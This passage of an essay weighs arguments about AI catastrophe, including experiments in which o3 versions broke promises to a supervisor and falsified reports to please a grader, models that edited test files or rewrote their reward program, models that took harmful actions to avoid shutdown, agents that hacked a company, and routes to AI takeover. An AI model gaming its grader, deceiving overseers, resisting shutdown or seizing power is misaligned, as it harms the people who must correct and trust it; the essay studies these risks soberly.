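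C is the computing power used in training, and L∞ is the part of the loss L that remains however much computing power is used. If C grows by the same factor every year, the gap between L and L∞ shrinks by the same percentage every year. The loss should therefore fall by less each year, but the yearly falls got larger.

One explanation is that AI had started to speed up research at OpenAI, but there are others. The commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and suggests that two years of ordinary human research then produced results all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, which fits gw's explanation. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz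 doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test data.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a break in the trend of OpenAI's loss but no matching break in two capability indices.

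METR also studied Anthropic and found that Anthropic's models had improved in capability about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI was probably the main cause, but Anthropic removed the detailed reasons from the public version.

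Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if that is right. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better software, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must have become about four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve times.

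The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. AI agents were then too weak to have caused that speedup. Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain a year later. If so, Anthropic's acceleration shows little about self-improvement.

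In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers each link in the feedback loop separately. The METR report made Davidson think better AI adds much more research labour than previously expected, which corresponds to a higher k in the model above. Davidson's view changed much less on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will limit what that labour can achieve, concluding that it "could still go either way".

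Some evidence from everyday work favours the sceptics. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that AI can complete inside companies with the length predicted by extrapolating from tests. At an 80% success rate, the predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

No scientific law supports either the sceptics or the worried researchers. A rapid acceleration would conflict with the long record of diminishing returns, but that record is a trend, and such trends have exceptions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. An acceleration that never ended would conflict with much firmer limits. For example, no model can push its average loss below the unpredictability of the text. But nobody knows how close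 present models are to the limits of what software can do, and the catastrophe argument needs only enough improvement to give AI a decisive advantage.

### Physics from three frames and weather a year ahead

Some accounts of how AI could overpower humanity assume much greater abilities. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple.

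Three frames give three positions, just enough to calculate one acceleration. At 30 frames a second, gravity makes the apple fall about a centimetre farther in the second interval than in the first. Einstein's theory changes Newton's prediction of that extra distance by around one part in a billion, which is less than a tenth of the width of an atom. A webcam can't detect such a small difference, so the likelihood ratio between the two theories is almost exactly 1.

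Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would think of general relativity, which it might do by listing simple theories. That doesn't conflict with established science, but listing theories wouldn't show which one was true. The stronger claim, that it could learn the laws of physics from a few frames of video, is about as implausible as a claim to have squared the circle, because the frames don't contain the necessary information. Real AI systems don't need to do this, since they train on physics textbooks.

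Chaotic systems set another limit. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that tiny errors in a description of the atmosphere grow until the forecast is useless. If an initial error δ grows exponentially at rate r, it reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after a time

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Forecast range grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurements help little. If errors double every two days, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, since errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster. Meteorologists usually put the limit for daily forecasts at around two weeks. The claim that an AI could predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year would therefore contradict well-tested science.

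This counts against stories in which an AI plans a takeover years ahead and foresees every human response, but much less against stories in which the AI corrects its plans as it goes, as generals and drivers do.

### Molecular nanotechnology

In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines the size of large molecules that would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together in exactly the right positions. Yudkowsky has described a scenario in which an AI designs proteins, orders them from a laboratory by email, and uses them to start building such machines. An AI with this technology could make weapons without relying on human factories.

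The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, argued in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He said that to control a reaction, a machine would have to control all the atoms around the reaction site, and there isn't room for that many fingers. The atoms would also stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that the machines wouldn't need a finger for each atom. He pointed to ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells by following genetic instructions.

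Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. This was a good reason to reject ribosomes as a precedent for everything Drexler wanted to build, but it didn't show that machines working without water would fail. In 2003 researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, so sticking doesn't always prevent a tool from placing an atom. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing could become.

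Drexler's machines therefore don't contradict any known law, but several steps towards building them are missing. Adding the word "rapid" makes the claim considerably less likely, because chemists can't calculate the behaviour of complicated molecules exactly. Even a very capable designer would probably need many rounds of experiments, each of which takes time. Both sides can only guess how many rounds it could skip.

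The main argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, superhuman weather forecasts or inferring physics from three frames of video. Cappelen and colleagues point out that it may not even depend on superintelligence, since millions of AIs with roughly human abilities could pose a threat if people put them in control of weapons and much of the economy. Suppose someone gives AI a 10% chance of being able to overpower humanity, with 1% through nanotechnology and 9% through other means. If a physicist then proved nanotechnology impossible, that credence should fall only to 0.09/0.99, or about 9.1%. Someone who is nearly certain that humanity would lose within days, mostly because they expect AI to use nanotechnology, should lower their credence much more.

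### Permanent control and perpetual motion

The same test applies to Yampolskiy's comparison between controlling a superintelligence forever and building a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible. As Koçak and colleagues describe the argument, such control would require a "perpetual safety machine". That would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more while the system modifies itself, when a single failure could be fatal.

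Permanent control of AI would not violate any law of nature, as a perpetual motion machine would. It does conflict with our experience that complex software has bugs, but that is a rule of thumb, and most bugs are harmless. Engineers have also proved that some small programs match their specifications, though a specification can itself be wrong.

Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand either, but people cross bridges because the risk is small. The important question is whether the risk from AI would add up over time. If the chance of losing control is 1% every year, the chance of keeping it for a century is about 37%, and for a thousand years about 0.004%. If the yearly chance starts at 1% but halves every decade, the chance of keeping control forever is about 82%. Yampolskiy has reason to doubt that the risk would fall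 like this, because AI systems would keep changing and becoming more capable. That argument is about engineering and how AI will develop, and it could be correct without relying on thermodynamics.

Some theorems seem to support Yampolskiy. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists "uncontainability" and "unpredictability of superhuman AI." Arguments for uncontainability usually start from Turing's theorem that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. It follows that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever cause harm. But engineers can try to build a program that they are able to check, even without a method that works for every program. Inferring from the general limit that they can't check the program they actually build is the same kind of mistake that Guerzhoy found in the proof that human-like AI is intractable.

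## Mechanism and precedent in AI catastrophe arguments

No known law of nature rules out AI systems that pursue unintended goals, or systems that could overpower people. How likely either kind of system is therefore depends on whether some chain of causes would produce it, and on what has happened in similar cases. Researchers have observed some links in that chain, but they have only arguments for others, and a few they have only imagined.

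### How training can produce an unintended goal

Developers train a modern language model rather than writing a goal into it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers want the model to do the tasks well, but the training program uses only the scores.

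The grader sometimes gives high scores to the wrong behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files.

A model can also learn the wrong thing from a grader that makes no mistakes. In an experiment published in 2022, an agent played a video game and earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway.

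Finding out why a capable model behaves well is harder. Suppose one model tries to do what its developers want and another tries to get high scores. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two behave identically. Good behaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence about which model the developers have.

### An experiment on reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made the two kinds of model behave differently by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

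They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers included the users' preference because a model trained only on the grader's might treat the two as the same.

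If R is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where R₁ is for the copy that thinks the grader prefers them and R₂ is for the copy that thinks users do. The result is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with users, and zero if the documents make no difference.

Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones across three features of coding style and 14 sets of tasks, though the trend was clear on some sets and weak or mixed on others. The measure changed much less during training when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, so the later versions had become more sensitive to the grader in particular.

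The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
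|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but often failed with a model trained to please users. They also tried it on Redwood's two models that had learned to edit the tests. On short programming tasks, one sided with the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 before it learned to cheat. The other's margin rose from 2 points to 15.

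This is good evidence that training can make a model prioritize its score over its developers' wishes. But it comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the public never used these versions of o3. Seeking a high score is also very different from seeking power. The researchers point out that a model that sought high scores above all might eventually try to seize control of the scoring, but the o3 versions did nothing on that scale.

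Researchers can accept that training goes wrong in this way and still think well of existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the usual argument for why an unintended goal would lead to a struggle for power. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes can both do more with extra money and computing power, and neither can do anything once switched off. Both therefore have a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, though nobody gave them those intermediate goals.

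A simple model illustrates why the argument is persuasive. Suppose a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any of nine others. If its goals rank the ten outcomes in random order, the chance that the shutdown outcome ranks first is 1 in 10. With 99 other outcomes, the chance is 1 in 100. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for most possible reward functions, the best strategy tends to keep more options open.

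One objection is that developers don't choose goals at random. They train systems to stop when asked, and a system that has learned this ranks shutdown highly no matter how many alternatives it has. The model above therefore shows what to expect if training fails to shape a system's goals, but not that training will fail.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that an agent with random desires would tend to protect those desires, leave less to chance and keep its later choices open. But Gallow finds no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument only weakly supports a prediction of catastrophe.

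Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how the argument uses the word "intelligence". To outdo people at everything, they argue, a system would need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on goals and reject foolish ones. But the argument assumes a system that is good only at finding means to a fixed end. This is a fair point about the word, but it offers limited reassurance, because some highly intelligent people have reflected on cruel goals and kept them, and a machine might be excellent at strategy without ever questioning its goal.

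A further gap lies between having a reason to seek power and acting on it. Suppose a system values complete control at 1 and a failed attempt, after which people shut it down, at 0. If it values continued cooperation with people at v, and an attempt would succeed with probability p, then it gains by trying only if

$$p > v$$

A system that can get 90% of what it wants by cooperating should attempt a takeover only if it is more than 90% likely to succeed. If its goals are modest, cooperating gets it almost everything it wants, so it may never have a good enough reason to attempt one.

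The same inequality should worry optimists, because p rises as systems become more capable. A system could cooperate for years while it was weak and then stop, without any change in its goals. Good behaviour by weak systems is therefore only limited evidence about what strong ones would do.

Instrumental convergence is a mechanism supported by argument. It makes some power-seeking plausible in systems with ambitious, long-term goals, but whether training produces such goals is a separate question.

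### How strong the evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help AI systems escape human control. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered the whole of it, and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. They then graded the evidence:

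| Grade | Properties |
|---|---|
| Highly plausible | None |
| Weakly plausible | Strategic deception, reward hacking, self-preservation, goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that only matched the right one in training), persuasion, agency |
| Speculative | Autonomous replication (a system copying itself and keeping the copies running) |
| Weakly implausible | Situational awareness (a system knowing what it is and what situation it is in) |

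The review's overall grade for loss of control was "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so a weakly plausible danger could be likely or unlikely.

The research on self-preservation illustrates why the grades are low. In one study, 16 models faced invented crises in which someone was about to shut them down, and some took harmful actions to prevent it. But the researchers left no harmless way for the models to achieve their goals. A model with no tendency to preserve itself might have acted the same way because it was playing a role or solving what looked like a puzzle. Suppose a model would take the harmful action 60% of the time if it tended to preserve itself, and 30% of the time if it was only following the story. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so observing the action would raise the odds that the model tends to preserve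 itself from, say, 1:10 to 1:5.

Evidence for reward hacking includes a study that trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. In fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, the models rewrote the program that set their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training against cheating didn't eliminate this behavior.

Uuk and colleagues chose influential studies, which are more likely than others to report striking results. All three reviewers are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. Neither fact suggests that they graded the evidence too low.

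The grades lag behind the technology because the reviewed studies tested systems released by mid-2025. The grade for situational awareness looks especially out of date. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a newer model, GPT-5.5, had to choose between the grader's preference and the user's, recognised that the choice was a test, and chose the user's for that reason. More generous scoring would have changed the grade from weakly implausible to weakly plausible even on the older evidence.

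In 2026, evidence also began to come from outside the laboratory. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, mentions OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face and Anthropic models that manipulated people online. OpenAI announced in August that it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

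These incidents partly answer the complaint that all the evidence comes from artificial settings. They show that agents can do serious unauthorised things to real people and companies, and that developers may not notice at once. None shows a system pursuing power over a long period, and none led to a lasting loss of control.

Cotra (2026) stresses in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* how little anyone can measure so far. When a model does well on tests of its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), it is hard to tell whether training improved its goals or taught it to pass the tests. This is the reward-seeking problem again, and it makes reassuring results weaker evidence, just as role-playing does for alarming results.

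### Routes to overpowering people

Writers who expect a takeover disagree about how it would happen. In Ajeya Cotra's 2022 scenario, a model understands that it is in training, behaves well to win trust, and seizes power after people have put it to work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of human-level AIs that would have less need to seize power, because people would already have given them much of it. AIs might even take over without resisting human orders, if competition pushed governments and companies to hand over one decision after another until nobody understood the decisions well enough to take them back.

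The best-known obstacles come from an essay in the magazine Noema, written after hundreds of experts signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argue that when one species has wiped out another, it did so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. They think AI can't yet do any of these by itself:

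- AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables. It could do without them only if machines ran every mine, factory, ship and power station, and robotics is advancing more slowly than software.
- AI can't hunt people unless governments give it control of weapons of mass destruction.
- AI affects the climate only through data centres, which people decide whether to build.

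Each of these would take years of visible work, so the essay calls them checkpoints, where people could see the danger growing and intervene. A superintelligent system might try to manipulate people into doing the work for it. To counter this, the essay proposes training people and building software against manipulation, as companies already do against fraudulent emails.

This is a strong argument against a sudden extinction caused by a system that tries to keep running, because the extinction would destroy the system's own power supply. The argument is much weaker against a permanent loss of human control, which also counts as AI catastrophe. Richards and colleagues compare AI's dependence on people to people's dependence on oxygen-producing plants. But people still cut down forests and decide which plants to grow. Conquerors have also depended on the labour of the people they ruled, which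 gave them a reason to keep those people alive but not to give them power.

The protection the checkpoints offer also depends on whether they would fail together. Suppose there are five, and people have a 40% chance of ignoring each one. If the checkpoints are independent, the chance that people ignore all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance of a fierce race between countries, in which people would ignore each checkpoint 90% of the time. Without a race, they would ignore each one about 19% of the time, which keeps the average at 40%. The chance that they ignore all five is now about 18%, nearly all of it from the race.

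Cappelen and colleagues raise the same issue about four ways humanity might survive. Science might never produce extremely powerful AI, people might ban it, the AI's goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is about 6%. At 10% each, it is 0.01%. Competition again makes the failures correlated, since countries that won't agree to a ban may also rush their safety testing.

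The links in the chain have very different support:

| Link | Support by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training rewards something its developers didn't intend | Observed many times |
| A model knowingly follows its grader against its developers' wishes | Observed in experiments |
| A model acts to prevent its own shutdown | Observed in artificial tests |
| An agent attacks computers outside its test | Observed in 2026 |
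| A system hides an unintended goal for months while gathering power | Argued for, with no known instance |
| A system copies itself and survives for long without human help | Researchers have tested parts of the task, with no known instance of the whole |
| Machines run the whole supply chain for chips and electricity | Imagined, though many separate parts are automated |
| AI systems defeat organised human resistance | Imagined, with no known instance |

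The links observed so far mostly concern goals, and most of those still missing concern power. A sceptic can reasonably say that the hardest steps have never happened, but nobody would expect to see the last steps before systems were capable of them. How much their absence counts against the danger depends, as with a failed search for a mechanism, on how likely people would have been to see them by now if the danger were real.

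### Why METR judged the risk low

METR reached a similar view of the models that existed in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the *Risk Report* fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

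The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but removed nothing from it.

Other METR work supports the point about capabilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, although the tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

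METR was much more confident that p in the takeover inequality was small than that the models had harmless goals. A low credence that depends on the models' weakness has to rise as they become more capable, unless evidence about their goals or the safeguards also improves.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

People often use history to set a starting credence in AI catastrophe, but they choose different precedents. Sceptics compare AI with earlier technologies, none of which ended humanity, or with earlier predictions of doom, all of which failed. Worried researchers point to species that died out after a more capable one arrived, and to societies that fell to better-armed invaders.

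The rule of succession shows how far apart these comparisons are. The counts of technologies, predictions and conquests below are invented, and the others are approximate:

| Comparison | Bad outcomes | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Major new technologies | 0 of 1,000 ended humanity | 0.1% |
| Dated predictions of the end of the world | 0 of 200 came true | 0.5% |
| Mammal species living alongside humans since 1500 | 80 of 6,500 died out | 1% |
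| Societies facing a much better-armed invader | 12 of 20 lost their independence | 59% |
| Other human species alive 100,000 years ago | 4 of 4 died out | 83% |

The highest figure is more than 800 times the lowest. The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of reference class. Only about 1% of mammal species have died out since 1500, but the survival of nearly all of them now depends on what people do with their habitats. If the outcome were loss of control instead of extinction, the same comparison would give a figure close to 100%.

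Each comparison also has defects. Richards and colleagues point out that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive. When plants spread across the land in the Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, they changed the atmosphere and may have helped to wipe out three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. Researchers also disagree about how much *Homo sapiens* contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals. The comparison with conquered peoples is weaker because humans design AI systems, test them in advance and supply their electricity, and no conquered people did this for its invaders.

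The sceptics' reference classes have problems too. Nearly all past technologies were tools that did nothing unless somebody used them. Failed prophecies are evidence of how readily people predict doom when it isn't coming, which affects how much weight a new warning deserves, but they reveal little about AI itself. The record also couldn't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

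A better approach than picking one class is to ask what would put AI in each. Let q be the credence that AI systems will become more capable than people and pursue goals of their own. If they do, conquest is the closer comparison, and if they don't, other technologies are. The table's figures then give

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 0.59\,q + 0.001\,(1-q)$$

The result is about 0.7% if q is 1%, 6% if q is 10%, and about 30% if q is 50%. Someone who thinks that people's control over electricity and chips makes conquest a poor guide should also replace 0.59 with a lower number. The argument about precedents then becomes an argument about mechanisms, which evidence such as the reward-seeking experiment can help settle.

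### Davidson's semi-informative priors

First-of-a-kind inventions, such as the aeroplane, are relevant to estimating when AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive work will arrive. In a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to make the starting probability for such estimates less arbitrary. Davidson asked what someone should expect if they knew when AI research began and how much effort had gone into it, but nothing about how well it was going. Because this person knows a little, Davidson called the resulting probabilities semi-informative priors.

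The rule of succession won't do as it stands. Applied in 1956, when AI became a research field, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year. Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, f. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}$$

When f is 1/2, this is the ordinary rule. Davidson chose f by looking at how often comparable projects succeed, including serious scientists' attempts to build ambitious technologies and attempts to resolve famous mathematical conjectures. Counting each year as a trial, Davidson preferred a value of about 1/300 and considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable.

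By 2020 there had been 64 failed years. For the 16 years to 2036, an f of 1/300 gives about a 4% chance of success, while the low value gives 1.5% and the high value gives 9%. Davidson also counted trials by the growth of research effort and computing power, which puts more trials into recent years because both had grown quickly. Combining these methods gave about an 8% chance by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

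A forecaster using this method still has to choose a reference class, but must state which projects AI resembles and can see how much the answer depends on that choice. A tenfold change in f changed the result by a factor of about six. Changing the definition of a trial could matter as much.

These figures are only priors, and later evidence has made them out of date. At the end of 2026, the yearly version with f at 1/300 gives a chance of 1/370, or about 0.3%, that such AI will arrive in 2027. It would give the same figure if AI had not improved at all since 1956, because it counts every year without complete success as a failure. But many of those years brought researchers closer to such AI, just as Fermi's test piles brought him closer to a working reactor.

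## The argument that AI catastrophe is an extraordinary claim

Sceptics about AI catastrophe often reason like this:

1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
2. The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe is extraordinary.
3. The evidence for it is ordinary.
4. So people should give it a very low credence.

David Thorstad has used the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" against predictions of very high existential risk. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a similar case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He complains that worried researchers offer no "testable hypothesis" and fall back on saying that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen.

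*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found that sceptical and worried forecasters agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that AI would kill everyone when humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried forecasters thought it extraordinary that humanity would go on surviving alongside something smarter.

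### Four reasons in one essay

Andreessen gives several kinds of reasons for finding the claim strange. One is that it evokes the killer robots "you see in the movies". But filmmakers choose plots that are exciting, and have made films about pandemics as well as ghosts, so a danger's appearance in films is hardly any evidence for or against it. The films have also made the idea of an AI catastrophe familiar to most people.

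Andreessen also calls the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "profound category error" (quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). He argues that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. If the claim were a category error, it would deserve a credence of practically zero. But the argument for catastrophe only requires AI to have goals in the sense that a chess program has the goal of checkmate. The program chooses moves that lead to checkmate, and finds others when its opponent blocks them. A toaster can't do this, but a machine doesn't have to be alive to do it, and nothing in established science implies that it does.

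The point about life makes more sense as an objection about mechanism. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, whereas people design AI. Koçak and colleagues found this argument in six of the optimistic chains of reasoning they extracted from the Lex Fridman podcast. Worried researchers reply that training can produce goals nobody chose, including goals that give a system a reason to avoid shutdown. This is a possible mechanism, though experiments support only its early steps.

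Finally, Andreessen writes that people own and control AI "like any other technology". No technology has ended humanity or taken control from it, so the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe of this kind lacks a precedent. The computer scientist Yann LeCun adds that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Koçak and colleagues compare his view with that of Roman Yampolskiy, who answers that an existential failure leaves no second chance to find one. How much the lack of precedent should lower a credence depends on the reference class, and plausible choices give very different answers.

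The sceptical argument goes wrong when people call the claim extraordinary for one reason and choose a prior that suits another. For example, they may correctly point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, but then assign a prior as low as they would for levitation, which conflicts with physics. Suppose the evidence for AI catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of 20. A prior of one in a million, which might suit a conflict with physics, gives a posterior of about 0.002%. A prior of 1%, which might suit a lack of precedent, gives about 17%.

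Sagan was also discussing reports of past events, whereas the claim about AI catastrophe is a prediction. Nobody can produce direct evidence of a future event, however likely it is. An engineer who warns that a dam will burst can only point to cracks and seepage, and it would be foolish to wait for the dam to burst before accepting the warning. Evidence about AI catastrophe likewise has to concern the steps that would lead to it.

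### A better version of the argument

Sceptics can make a stronger case without the word "extraordinary" by arguing that nothing like an AI catastrophe has happened, that it would require several uncertain steps, and that long chains of reasoning about society usually go wrong somewhere. Hume similarly warned in his essay "Of Commerce" against trying to "connect too long a chain of consequences together".

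Suppose an AI catastrophe requires six steps: AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, has harmful goals, hides them, gains resources, defeats attempts to stop it, and does permanent damage. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of all six is about 1.6%. A detailed story is less probable than a vague one for the same reason.

Each of these figures has to be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. A powerful system that is hiding harmful goals is much more likely than an ordinary one to try to gain resources. If the first two steps stay at 50% and the other four rise to 80%, the total is about 10%. Catastrophe could also happen in other ways, such as people gradually handing over control to systems that hide nothing, and the chances of those routes have to be added to the total.

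A sceptic must also avoid counting the lack of precedent twice. If they give a step only 50% because of it, it is not a further reason to lower the overall probability.

Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions on the podcast rested on only slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. Even if every premise had an 80% chance of being true and each conclusion needed all of its premises, the extra premises would make the pessimistic conclusions only about 8% less probable.

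This version of the argument can justify a credence of around 1%, but hardly one in a million. With six steps, a credence of one in a million would mean giving each step only a 10% chance, even after all the earlier ones had happened, and giving almost no chance to any other route to catastrophe.

### The objection that nobody can estimate the probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability, not that the probability is low.

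An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI to provide such an estimate. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact without having seen one, because they understand how the frequency of impacts falls as asteroids get larger. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so estimates depend on the judgement of forecasters, who disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) put it at least a hundred times lower.

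Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's record can't settle who is right. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who does too but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score.

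The number is so large partly because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. A test made up entirely of rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and the forecasts are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the events happens. But such a test would not show whether the forecaster's skill extends to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point persuasively, saying that a good record on elections wouldn't make anyone believe the same person's forecast that aliens will land within a year.

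They also suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high. One reason they give is that people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, which seems plausible. Another is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, so forecasters report the top of their range to be safe. Reporting a high number for this reason isn't necessarily biased. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million has an overall credence of about 0.5%, and reporting that credence gives the best expected score.

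The objection that no sound method supports a credence of 10% also applies to a credence of 0.01%, so sceptics can't use it to argue that the credence should be very low.

Governments also have to act on some view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. That is sensible because an invasion seems very unlikely, even though nobody has accident records or a good theory to base an estimate on. Policy may not need a precise figure. If a safety rule is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 0.1%, people who estimate the risk at 1% and at 20% can both support it.

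Cappelen and colleagues respond to the difficulty by splitting the question into smaller ones. This shows where people disagree, but the overall estimate is still a guess because it is the product of four guesses.

These replies don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower point. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise and object only to its use in public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's number alone is not such a reason.

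### The claim that catastrophe is ordinary

Some worried writers try to turn the slogan around. The online post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* derives "AI ruin" from five "axioms":

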